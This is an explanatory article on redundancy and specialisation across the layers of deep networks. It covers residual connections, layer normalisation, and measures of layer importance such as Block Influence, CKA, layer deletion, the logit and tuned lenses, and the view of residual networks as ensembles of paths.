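# Redundancy and specialisation across the layers of deep networks

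## Layers, the residual stream and the meanings of redundancy

A deep neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), transforms it using weights learned in training, and passes a new vector on. The number of layers is the network's depth. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96. Researchers have repeatedly found that they can delete, swap or merge some layers of a trained network with little loss of performance, while removing certain others ruins the network. They describe the first finding as redundancy and the second as specialisation. Each term covers several distinct properties, and a network can have one of these properties without the others.

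### Plain stacks and skip connections

In a plain stack, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built image classifiers of this kind, known as VGG, with 11 to 19 layers of weights. If h(l) is the vector that enters layer l, and f is that layer's computation, then a plain stack follows the rule

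h(l+1) = f(h(l)).

Nothing from layer 3 reaches layer 5 except through layer 4.

Greater depth helped VGG up to 19 layers, where the error rate levelled off. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) then showed that plain stacks of layers can get worse as they get deeper. Its 34-layer plain network misclassified 28.54% of validation images, against 27.94% for an 18-layer one. The deeper network also did worse on its training images, so overfitting could not explain the gap. A 34-layer network could in principle match an 18-layer one if its 16 extra layers copied their input unchanged, but training failed to find a solution even that good.

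Their remedy was the skip connection, a route that carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to what the layer computes:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l)).

In this residual equation, the function f now supplies only the update, which is the difference between the layer's output state and its input state. A layer with nothing useful to contribute can leave the vector unchanged by shrinking its update to zero, which is easier to learn than copying the input. With skip connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, compared with 27.88% for an 18-layer network with the same connections. The updates these networks learned were generally small, which bears on how much each layer matters.

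Applying the equation repeatedly gives a sum, as He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, pointed out. For three layers, with a subscript for each layer's own weights,

h(3) = h(0) + f₀(h(0)) + f₁(h(1)) + f₂(h(2)).

In a residual network of any depth, the final vector is the initial vector plus every layer's update, whereas a plain stack of layers amounts to a chain of multiplications. The sum is exact only if the skip connections carry their vectors unaltered, and altering them hurts performance. In one study, a 110-layer network reached 6.61% error with ordinary skip connections, but its error stayed above 20% when the researchers halved the vector on every skip connection and trained the network again.

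The updates are added together, but they are not independent. The vector h(2) contains the first two updates, so a change to an early layer alters the input of every later one. How strongly the later updates depend on the earlier ones is an empirical question, and much of the dispute over redundancy is about the answer. The equation makes a layer easy to delete, because removing f and keeping the skip connection gives h(l+1) = h(l). In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted layers from residual image networks this way and found that most single deletions made no noticeable difference to performance, while deleting any layer of a VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance.

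### The transformer block

Most current evidence on redundancy comes from transformer language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation. A transformer first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, called its embedding. Each layer, or block, then applies two sublayers in turn. The attention sublayer moves information between positions in the text by adding to each token's vector a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. The feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, processes each token's vector separately, with the same weights at every position. Each sublayer has its own skip connection.

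Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all layers so far. They say that layers "read" from the stream and "write" to it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. Layer 40 can therefore use what layer 3 wrote without the layers in between having to pass it on, which is impossible in a plain stack.

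Transformers also normalise their vectors. Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Vaswani and colleagues normalised the stream itself after every addition, which is now called Post-LN. Pre-LN instead normalises only the copy of the stream that enters each sublayer. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) compare the two in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*. In simplified notation, where x is the state between the two sublayers, the two arrangements are as follows.

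| Step | Post-LN | Pre-LN |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | x = Norm(h(l) + Attention(h(l))) | x = h(l) + Attention(Norm(h(l))) |
| Feed-forward | h(l+1) = Norm(x + MLP(x)) | h(l+1) = x + MLP(Norm(x)) |
| After the last layer | Predict | Normalise once, then predict |

Pre-LN became more common than Post-LN because it is easier to train. Xiong and colleagues trained a Post-LN model to translate German into English. It scored about 34 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, when training began with a "warm-up" period of very small steps, but only 8.45 without the warm-up. Pre-LN models without warm-up did about as well as Post-LN models with it. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) describes Pre-LN as the default in most large language models, but notes as a drawback that the mean and variance of the stream grow from layer to layer. An update of a given size therefore changes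 a late state proportionally less than an early one. However, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, report a modified version of Post-LN that trains stably at more than 1,000 layers and outperforms Pre-LN at every depth they compared, from 64 to 1,024 layers.

After the last layer, the model converts each token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into predicted probabilities for the next token. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

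KL divergence compares two sets of predictions, so unlike perplexity it doesn't require a text with known continuations. It is the sum, over all possible tokens, of the logarithm of the ratio between the token's two probabilities, weighted by the first probability. It is zero when the predictions agree exactly. KL divergence can measure how far altering a layer shifts a model's predictions, whether or not they get worse.

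### Four senses of redundancy

Redundancy can mean that two layers hold similar states. For example, the vector after layer 21 may point in almost the same direction as the vector after layer 20. This is expected in a residual network, because the later state is the earlier state plus one update, and a small update leaves the direction almost unchanged. High similarity between neighbouring layers is therefore weak evidence that a layer is useless, especially as a small update may still determine the next token.

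Redundancy can also mean that the network performs about as well with a layer removed. This applies to one layer in one network on one test, and the result may differ on another test. *CascadeFormer* (2026) divides existing methods for finding redundant layers into those that infer low importance from similar outputs and those that remove the layer and record the change in perplexity.

Layers are exchangeable if they can stand in for each other. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) distinguishes two tests of this. Replacement copies one layer's weights into the other layer's place, so that one computation runs twice and the other not at all. Interchange swaps the two layers, so that both still run, but in a different order. Across all the models and pairs Garcia tested, interchange disturbed the predictions no more than replacement did, which makes sense because interchange keeps both layers.

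The last meaning of redundancy is shared information. Two parts of a network are redundant in this sense to the extent that they carry the same information about the input or the next token, even if their vectors differ. For example, two layers might both record that a sentence is in French, but in different directions of the residual stream, so comparing their updates would show little similarity.

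Two layers can be redundant in the sense that they are exchangeable, even though neither is removable. Suppose that each adds the same fixed vector u to the stream, and that the right prediction requires 2u. Exchanging the layers or overwriting one with the other changes nothing, but deleting either leaves the stream one u short, so the prediction fails.

Such gaps also occur in practice. Garcia compared ways of choosing which layer to delete from Qwen3-8B, a language model with 36 layers. One method used CKA, a score for how alike two layers' states are over the same inputs. It selected layer 7, and deleting that layer raised perplexity by 9.6%. Choosing by interchange led to layer 17, and deleting it raised perplexity by only 2.5%. When three layers were deleted, the increases were 24.3% with CKA and 10.2% with interchange. This is one model in a single-author preprint, so the size of the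 gap may differ in other models, but the result shows that deleting the layer with the most similar states does not always do the least harm.

In other networks the two senses of redundancy coincide. Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, deleted runs of consecutive layers from three models that reconstruct camera positions and 3D scenes from photographs. In one model, the similarity between the states before and after a run tracked the damage from deleting it, with correlations above 0.9. Similarity can thus be a quick guide to which layers are removable, but only deleting layers can confirm that it works for a given network.

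### Three senses of specialisation

Specialisation is the degree to which a layer does work that other layers, or the same layer at another depth, cannot do. A layer may be specialised by position, meaning that its work belongs at a particular depth. Garcia tested replacement on all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium, an older language model with 24 layers. For the best-matched pairs, most of them among layers 4 to 8, replacement changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of about 0.04. For the first two layers, the divergence was 2.60. In this model, middle layers can replace each other fairly well, but no other layer can replace the first.

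Layers specialise by function when they carry out different kinds of operation. *Priming* (2026) starts from the premise that trained transformer layers do this despite their identical architecture, with some mostly mixing information between nearby tokens and others taking part in circuits that span the whole text. Some functions need several layers working together. Elhage and colleagues studied induction heads, parts of attention sublayers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and use what followed it to predict what comes next. Among their small models, only those with at least two attention layers developed these heads.

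A layer is specialised by task if it is necessary for some tasks but not others. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, cite an earlier experiment in which removing half of a model's layers had no significant effect on its performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but did affect its performance on mathematics. Testing on MMLU alone would have suggested that the removed layers were redundant.

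A layer can be both specialised and redundant. If two layers perform the same rare operation, each is specialised by function, but the network may still work without one of them as long as the other remains.

### Depth and training time

Researchers use the word "development" for two largely unrelated processes. One happens during the forward pass, the single run from input to output, in which the weights stay fixed and the stream changes from layer to layer. Csordás and colleagues, for example, used ten school mathematics problems to measure the size of each layer's update relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The relative size held fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers.

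The other process is training, in which the weights change over many thousands of steps. *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers* (2025) tracks a specialisation score during training. The score measures how much a layer's attention patterns vary with the place of tokens in a sequence's hierarchical structure. It rose quickly early on, plateaued, and shifted again later as the models began to generalise to unfamiliar sequences.

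A phrase such as "late redundancy" can therefore mean redundancy in layers near the output or redundancy that appears near the end of training, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The two can interact, however. In two sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training, Garcia found that the gap between the replacement and interchange scores grew between the untrained and finished models. Whether two layers count as exchangeable may thus depend on both their position and the stage of training at which they are tested.

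### Four views of why layers look redundant

One view is that the layers of a residual network make many small, overlapping corrections to a shared sum, so removing any one of them does little harm. Veit and colleagues instead attribute this resilience to the network being a collection of many paths of different lengths, which behaves like an ensemble of shallower networks and keeps half of its paths when a layer is removed. Another view is that the network is divided into successive stages with different jobs, so layers resemble their neighbours within a stage but cannot do the work of another stage. *Mix-LN* (2024) and *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) blame the design itself, arguing that Pre-LN leaves the later layers of deep models with too little effect on the stream. The last view treats redundancy as information that several parts of a network carry at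 once, which may not show up in the similarity of their states or the effect of deleting them.

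## How redundancy and specialisation are measured

No single measurement covers every sense of redundancy, because a layer can barely change the residual stream and still determine the output. Some measures compare the states before and after a layer, or compare the layer's update with the stream. Others alter the network and record what changes, or turn an intermediate state into a prediction. The computation required ranges from a few seconds of arithmetic to training dozens of models, and different measures can identify different layers as redundant in the same network.

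A small example with two-dimensional vectors shows how they work. The stream entering a layer is (10, 0), and the layer adds the update (0, 1), so the state after it is (10, 1). The model chooses between two answers, A and B. A's logit, or score, is always 0.5, and B's logit is the second coordinate of the final state. For simplicity, the example has no normalisation, and the layer is the last one unless stated otherwise. With the layer, B has a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.62. Removing the layer lowers B's logit to 0 and its probability to 0.38, so the model answers A.

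### Similarity of states

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. For the states before and after the example layer, it is 100 / (10 × 10.05), or 0.995. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, turn this into a score for each layer, called Block Influence:

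BI(l) = 1 − average of cos(h(l), h(l+1)).

The average covers every token in a sample of text, which needs no labels, and one pass through the model supplies the states for all layers. Men and colleagues then delete the layers with the lowest scores. They reason that a layer with a low score changes the stream little and so matters less, but the example layer scores 0.005 and the answer still depends on it.

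Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, use the angle itself. Their angular distance is

d = arccos(cosine similarity) / π,

which is 0 for the same direction and 1 for opposite directions. In the example it is about 0.032. They measure it only at the last token of each text, because in these models a token's vector depends on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last vector reflects the whole text. They averaged the distance over 10,000 samples of web text.

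For a single pair of states, a larger angular distance always means a larger Block Influence, but the two scores grow at different rates. If the update doubles to (0, 2), angular distance roughly doubles to 0.063, while Block Influence roughly quadruples to 0.019. A few large changes therefore affect an average over many tokens more with Block Influence than with angular distance.

Gromov and colleagues also compare states several layers apart. To remove n layers, they calculate the distance between h(l) and h(l+n) for every possible starting layer l, then delete the run of layers with the smallest distance. The layer after the deleted run now receives h(l) instead of h(l+n), so a small distance means that the direction of its input has hardly changed. The distance across a run can differ from the sum of its layers' individual scores. If one layer adds (0, 1) and the next adds (0, −1), both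 change the stream, but the distance across the pair is zero.

Cosine-based scores ignore length. As *FinerCut* (2024) notes, two vectors of different lengths have an angular distance of zero if they point the same way. A layer that adds (1, 0) to (10, 0) therefore has the same Block Influence as a layer that adds nothing. This is a counterexample to the argument in *Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs* (Saikumar and Varghese, 2025) that the update must have vanished when the cosine reaches 1. In a Pre-LN network, the added length would hardly affect the next sublayer, but it would make every later update smaller relative to the residual stream.

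The same formula can score parts of a layer. It compares the stream before and after attention to score the attention sublayer, and before and after the MLP to score the MLP.

CKA, or centred kernel alignment, compares how two layers arrange a whole set of inputs. The layers don't need to use the same directions or even have the same width. For m inputs, the calculation starts with an m-by-m table for each layer, called a Gram matrix. In the linear version, the entry for two inputs is the dot product of their states. Centring each table removes the effect of adding the same vector to every state. In the form that *RL's Razor* (2025) gives, the score is then

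CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where K and L are the centred tables, ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. This is a cosine similarity between two tables. *MIPIC* (2026) writes the top line as the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence, which differs only by a factor that cancels out.

The CKA score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating all the states of a layer, or multiplying them all by the same number, does not change it, according to *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). Stretching the states along one axis can change it, because CKA is not invariant to every invertible linear map, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) points out.

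CKA needs several inputs, so suppose two French texts each have the state (10, 0) and two English texts each have the state (−10, 0). The layer adds (0, 1) to one text in each language and (0, −1) to the other. The dot product of the two French states falls from 100 to 99, and every other entry in the table also changes by 1. CKA between the two layers is 0.99995, but deleting the layer changes the answer for half of the texts. If the layer instead adds (0, 1) to all four texts, centring removes the shift and CKA is exactly 1, although deleting the layer now changes every answer.

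In this case the contrast between the languages dominates the table. *RL's Razor* describes a variant of CKA, called CKNNA, which counts only pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours at both layers and is therefore more sensitive to local differences. Like Block Influence, CKA needs only one pass over unlabelled text, but it then needs a calculation for each pair of layers. The tables grow with the square of the number of inputs, but linear CKA has an equivalent formula in which the size of the matrices depends on the widths of the layers instead.

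### Size and direction of updates

A more direct way to see how much a layer changes the stream is to divide the length of its update by the length of the stream:

r = ‖u‖ / ‖h‖, where u = h(l+1) − h(l).

In the example, r is 1/10. Csordás and colleagues calculate this ratio for whole layers and for each sublayer. For the MLP, they divide the length of its output by the length of the stream after attention's output has been added. Unlike Block Influence, the ratio registers an update that changes only the stream's length.

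The result depends on how tokens are averaged. Csordás and colleagues average the ratios of individual tokens, whereas Saikumar and Varghese divide the total length of all attention updates by the total length of all streams. Suppose two tokens have streams of length 10 and 1,000, and both receive an update of length 1. The average ratio is about 0.05, but the ratio of the totals is only about 0.002, because the longer stream makes up most of the total stream length. Using the second method, Saikumar and Varghese obtained about 1.4 in the first layer of LLaMA-13B, a 40-layer language model, and about 0.08 in the last.

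The cosine between a layer's update and the residual stream measures the update's direction relative to the stream. Csordás and colleagues interpret a cosine of zero as the layer writing a new feature, a negative cosine as erasing what is already there, and a positive cosine as strengthening it. If the stream is (10, 0), the update (0, 1) has a cosine of 0 and counts as a new feature, (1, 0) has a cosine of 1 and counts as strengthening, and (−1, 0) has a cosine of −1 and counts as erasing.

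There are two reasons to be cautious when interpreting the cosine between a layer's update and the stream. Networks probably store more features than they have dimensions, so features overlap and a new one need not be at right angles to the stream. A layer may also write and erase at the same time. For example, the update (−1, 1) has a cosine of −0.71 with the stream, which suggests erasing, but it also writes the 1 that makes the model answer B.

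Together, the relative size r and this cosine, c, determine the similarity between the states before and after the layer:

cos(h, h + u) = (1 + rc) / √(1 + 2rc + r²).

For a single token, Block Influence combines the size of an update and its direction relative to the residual stream into one number, which loses some information. A value near zero can mean a small update or a larger one parallel to the stream.

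Saikumar and Varghese also propose a score, Gate-Norm, that can be computed without running the model on any text. An attention sublayer uses two weight matrices, the query and key matrices, to score how relevant each token is to each other token. Gate-Norm multiplies these matrices and measures the size of the product. If the product is tiny, all the relevance scores are close to zero, attention spreads evenly, and each token receives nearly the same mixture of information. Saikumar and Varghese scored a 13-billion-parameter model this way in under a second on a graphics processor.

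Gate-Norm measures how selectively attention can treat different tokens, so it is only indirect evidence about the size of a sublayer's update. The argument that an attention sublayer with a low Gate-Norm is dispensable depends on first subtracting the mixture that all tokens share. A sublayer that adds the same vector, such as (0, 1), to every token can therefore have a Gate-Norm of zero even when that update determines the answer.

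### Deleting and exchanging layers

None of these scores shows whether the output depends on a layer. For that, researchers delete or exchange layers and compare the network's predictions before and after, using perplexity, task accuracy or KL divergence. After deletion in the example, the KL divergence of the original prediction from the altered one is

0.62 × ln(0.62/0.38) + 0.38 × ln(0.38/0.62) ≈ 0.122.

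*FinerCut* considers the angular and Euclidean (straight-line) distances between the original and altered logits, as well as a statistical distance. Here the angular distance is 0.35 and the Euclidean distance is 1. Euclidean distance has the drawback that adding the same number to every altered logit can change it without changing any probability.

The following table compares four possible updates to the stream (10, 0).

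| Update | Relative size | Cosine with stream | Block Influence | KL after deletion | Answer with layer | Answer without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.122 | B | A |
| (1, 0) | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A | A |
| (−1, 1) | 0.14 | −0.71 | 0.006 | 0.122 | B | A |
| (0, −3) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.356 | A | A |

Deleting the update (0, −3) produces the largest KL divergence, but the model still answers A, because the update only makes it more confident in that answer. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test would miss this effect, and KL divergence alone would not show that the answer stayed the same.

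Testing every layer requires one altered run per layer. Testing every set of layers is usually impractical, since there are 376,992 ways to choose five layers from 36. One shortcut is to score each layer once and delete those that appear least important. Another is to delete one layer, score the remaining layers again, and repeat, which takes more runs but accounts for the layers already missing.

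Replacement and interchange test pairs of layers. Garcia measures replacement in both directions, first copying layer j over layer i and then copying layer i over layer j. For each direction he averages the KL divergence over a set of prompts, and he keeps the larger average:

d_replacement(i, j) = max(KL with j copied over i, KL with i copied over j).

Interchange produces the same network whichever layer comes first in the pair, so it needs only one average.

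Suppose a second layer, Q, follows the example layer, P, and adds (1, 0) to any input. The final state is (11, 1). Interchanging the layers leaves this unchanged, so the KL divergence is 0. Copying Q over P gives (12, 0), which changes the answer to A, with a divergence of 0.122. Copying P over Q gives (10, 2), which raises the probability of B, with a divergence of 0.105. The replacement distance is the larger value, 0.122. The order of these two layers doesn't affect the output, but replacing either with a copy of the other does.

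Garcia calls two layers strongly similar if their replacement distance is below 0.05, conditionally similar from 0.05 up to 0.10, and not similar at 0.10 or more. These cut-offs depend partly on his decision to keep the larger of the averages for the two replacement directions. Over 32 neighbouring pairs in Qwen3-8B, the mean distance was 1.13 by this rule and 0.75 when he averaged the two directions, but both rules ranked the pairs in almost the same order.

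The number of layer pairs grows quickly with depth. Garcia tested every pair in GPT-2 Medium using 100 prompts of 128 tokens. For the deeper Qwen3-8B, he used 500 prompts but tested only the 102 pairs that were at most three layers apart, so the test could not find exchangeable layers further apart.

The permutation score in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* also uses interchange, but measures the change in the model's loss:

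P(i, j) = |loss after interchange − original loss| / original loss.

If interchanging two layers raises the loss from 2.60 to 2.73, the score is 0.05. The network's score is the average over all pairs, and a higher value means that its layers are less interchangeable. An interchange that lowers the loss gets the same score as one that raises it by the same amount. The score can also miss changes that cancel out, when predictions improve for some tokens and get worse for others, but KL divergence would detect both.

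### The effect on later layers

Deleting a layer can also show whether later layers use its work. Csordás and colleagues skip a layer s, run the same prompt again, and record how much the update of each later layer l changes. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* calls this the causal score:

C(s, l) = ‖u(l) − ū(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖,

where u(l) is the original update of layer l and ū(l) is its update when the model skips s.

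In the two-layer example, Q always adds (1, 0), so the causal score of P on Q is 0, even though deleting P changes the model's answer. If Q instead copied the second coordinate of its input into the first, it would add (1, 0) when P was present and (0, 0) when P was missing, giving a score of 1. A low causal score thus means that later layers do much the same with or without the earlier one, but the earlier layer may still contribute directly to the output.

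Csordás and colleagues take the largest value over all tokens and prompts, because a model might need some late layers only for the occasional deep computation. This reveals rare dependence, but one unusual token can determine the result. They also measure the change in the output as the length of the difference between the two probability vectors, which they chose over KL divergence because it gave clearer plots.

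A layer may affect the current token and later tokens differently. To measure its effect on later tokens separately, Csordás and colleagues choose a position in the text, skip the layer only for tokens up to that position, and measure changes only at the tokens after it, so any change must have come through attention.

Skipping a layer can affect a later layer directly, or indirectly by changing the layers in between. The ordinary causal score includes both effects. Researchers isolate the direct effect by subtracting the skipped layer's update from the input of one later layer at a time, without passing the change on.

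Another test replaces one token's state at a given depth with an average state that carries no information specific to that token. If replacements at or beyond some depth don't change the prediction, the model has finished using that token's state by that depth.

### Scores for a whole network

Several of these measures have a version that gives one number for the whole model. For a network of N layers, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* averages each layer's causal scores on all later layers, averages the results over the network, and divides by √N. The division gives a deeper model a lower score than a shallower one with the same average effect. If that average is 0.4, a 12-layer model scores 0.115 and a 48-layer model scores 0.058.

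Its usefulness score is the fraction of layers for which replacing the layer with a linear map raises the loss by more than 10%. For each layer, the procedure finds the linear map that best predicts the layer's output from its input, puts the map in the layer's place, and measures the loss. The score therefore counts layers whose nonlinear computation matters. A linear map can turn (10, 0) into (10, 1), so the example layer would not count as useful, even though deleting it changes the answer. The cut-off is also fairly strict. In a model with a perplexity of 13.5, a layer counts only if the linear map raises perplexity above about 17.5.

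The depth score of Csordás and colleagues is the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance:

depth score = Σ l × e(l) / Σ e(l),

where e(l) is a measure of importance, such as the layer's effect on later layers at future tokens. If layers 1 and 2 have importances of 3 and 1, the score is 1.25. A higher score means that the important layers sit later in the network, so comparing easy and hard problems can show whether harder ones draw on later layers. D_eff, another number for a whole model, describes the accumulated stream and, according to *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), does not measure the importance of individual layers.

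All of these scores describe models that are already trained. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) train new models to test whether extra depth is useful. They hold the number of parameters at roughly 400 million and vary the shape from 16 wide layers to 70 narrow ones. If the deeper model predicts text better, that design benefits from using its parameters for depth rather than width. Their main comparison covers ten designs, and each 400-million-parameter model trains on about 8 billion tokens. This test therefore takes far more compute than the others, and it does not identify which layers are redundant.

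### Reading predictions and information from a state

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's output step to an intermediate state:

logit lens(h) = Norm(h) × W,

where W is the matrix that converts a state into logits. The result is the prediction the model would make if all later layers were missing. In the example, the lens gives A before the layer and B after it.

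Csordás and colleagues compare the lens's prediction at each depth with the final prediction. They calculate the KL divergence between the two and count how many tokens are among the five most likely in both.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that the logit lens can mislead, because a model may represent the same feature differently at different depths, while W suits only the final state. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens consistently favoured some tokens over others. Averaged over many texts, its predictions differed from the model's final predictions by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits at most depths. The same comparison between a small and a large Pythia model gave only 0.0068 bits.

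Their tuned lens adds a translation for each layer before the output step:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b).

Each depth has its own matrix A and vector b. Training adjusts them to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction, while the model's weights stay fixed. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps on about 66 million tokens in total.

The translation can also predict what later layers will do. Suppose the example layer adds (0, 1) to every input. The tuned lens can learn b = (0, 1) and give the answer B before the layer has run, but the model still needs the layer to produce that answer. An early, accurate reading from a tuned lens therefore does not prove that the remaining layers can be removed.

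A probe is a small model, often a linear classifier, trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a state. In the example with four texts, the first coordinate is 10 for French and −10 for English, so a probe can identify the language from the state before the layer or the state after it. But the choice between A and B depends only on the second coordinate.

Belrose and colleagues warn that a probe trained on correct labels may learn things the model has not. Training the tuned lens on the model's own predictions reduces this risk. They also warn that probes can rely on features that play no part in the model's performance. To check whether the tuned lens does this, they identified the directions in the state that most influenced the lens and removed them from the model's states. These directions tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output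 too.

Csordás and colleagues similarly use linear maps to compare two models of different depth. They train a map from every layer of the smaller model to every layer of the larger one, then divide the length of each prediction error by the length of the target state. A low error means that a linear map can recover most of the larger model's state from the smaller model's. Lenses and probes usually examine one state at a time. Another method, information decomposition, is needed to separate the information that two parts both contain from the information available only when they are combined.

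### What each measure tests

In the table below, a "pass" means running the model once over the sample of text.

| Measure | What it compares | Cost | Sense of redundancy or specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Influence, angular distance | Direction of the stream before and after one or more layers | One pass | Redundancy: similar states |
| CKA | How two layers arrange the same inputs | One pass, then a calculation per pair | Redundancy: similar states |
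| Relative update | Length of the update and of the stream | One pass | Redundancy: similar states |
| Cosine of update and stream | Direction of the update and of the stream | One pass | Specialisation by function (writing, erasing or strengthening) |
| Gate-Norm | Query and key weights | No pass | Redundancy: removable attention sublayers (indirectly) |
| Deletion | Output with and without a layer | One pass per layer | Redundancy: removable layers; specialisation by task, if repeated on several tasks |
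| Replacement | Output before and after copying one layer over another | Two passes per pair | Redundancy: exchangeable layers; specialisation by position |
| Interchange, permutation score | Output or loss before and after two layers trade places | One pass per pair | Redundancy: exchangeable layers; specialisation by position |
| Causal score | Later updates with and without an earlier layer | One pass per layer | Redundancy: layers that later layers can do without |
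| Usefulness score | Loss with a layer and with a linear map in its place | One fit and one pass per layer | Redundancy: layers that a linear map can replace |
| Logit lens | Intermediate and final predictions | One pass | Redundancy: shared information about the next token |
| Tuned lens | Translated intermediate predictions and final predictions | Training one translation per layer | Redundancy: shared information about the next token |
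| Probe | A state and a chosen property of the input | Training one probe per layer and property | Redundancy: shared information about that property |

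## The view that layers make many small overlapping corrections

When many layers correct much the same errors and one of them is missing, the others still move the sum that every layer adds to in the right direction. Two versions of this idea appeared in 2016 in work on image networks. One treats a network as a large collection of short paths whose outputs add up, and the other treats it as successive estimates of the same features. Researchers studying language models have since used the idea to predict that one part of the loss should halve whenever the depth doubles.

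### Eight paths through three blocks

A residual block is a unit with its own skip connection. Suppose that a network has three of them, which compute the functions A, B and C. If h is the input, substituting each state into the next block gives

h(1) = h + A(h)

h(2) = h + A(h) + B(h + A(h))

h(3) = h + A(h) + B(h + A(h)) + C(h + A(h) + B(h + A(h))).

At each block a signal can go through the function or around it. Three such choices give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths: one around every block, three through a single block (A, B or C), three through two blocks (AB, AC or BC), and one through all three. Veit and colleagues call this the "unraveled view" of the network. If the functions are linear, the final state is exactly the sum of eight terms, one per path:

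h(3) = h + Ah + Bh + Ch + BAh + CAh + CBh + CBAh.

Real blocks are nonlinear, so applying C to a sum gives a different result from applying C to each part and adding the results. In practice, the eight paths are therefore routes through the network, and one cannot calculate a separate output for each.

A residual network with n blocks has 2^n paths, because a path can go through or skip each block. Each deletion of a block halves that number. In a network with three blocks, A, B and C, deleting B removes the four paths that pass through it and leaves the other four intact. A plain stack of the same blocks has only the path ABC, so deleting B breaks it.

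### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues tested this view on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a 15-layer VGG network and a 110-layer residual network, whose 54 blocks contain two layers of weights each. Deleting any single layer from the VGG network reduced it to chance level, an error of about 90% with ten classes. In the residual network, deleting a single block had a noticeable effect only when the block was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution, and even that effect was modest.

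An ensemble is a set of models whose predictions are averaged, and its performance declines smoothly as models are removed. The next experiment tested whether the network behaves the same way by deleting several blocks at once. Error rose smoothly with the number of deletions. With ten blocks deleted, 2^44 of the 2^54 paths remained, which is 1 in 1,024 (misstated in the paper as roughly one in a million). Error was then around 0.2, up from about 0.06 for the full network. That is a real loss but far from collapse, though performance fell severely after twenty deletions.

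The researchers also swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, which puts some late computations before early ones and creates paths that never existed in training. The error again rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling. They could only swap blocks with matching input and output dimensions, so no block moved to a part of the network that works at a different resolution.

### The short paths

The number of blocks on a path follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 54 coin tosses. The average path passes through 27 of the 54 blocks, and more than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35.

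These typical paths contribute little to training. Training adjusts weights using the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with each weight or state. The gradient is computed backwards from output to input. Veit and colleagues sampled single paths of each length by sending the gradient through the chosen blocks and around the others. The gradient's size shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. They multiplied the size for each length by the number of paths of that length and found that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

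As a check, they trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each training step, so that long paths never took part. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the fully trained network, a difference that was not statistically significant. All 54 blocks were available at test time, so the result shows that training can do without long paths, but not that a 23-block network would perform as well.

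Short paths also survive deletion better. The formula in the paper gives the following shares of surviving paths in a 54-block network.

| Blocks on the path | Paths left after 10 deletions | Paths left after 20 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 0.04% | Below 0.001% |

This helps explain why the network tolerates ten deletions better than twenty. After twenty, about 17 billion paths remain, but they include few of the short ones that mattered in training. The total number of paths is therefore a poor guide to how many deletions a network can tolerate.

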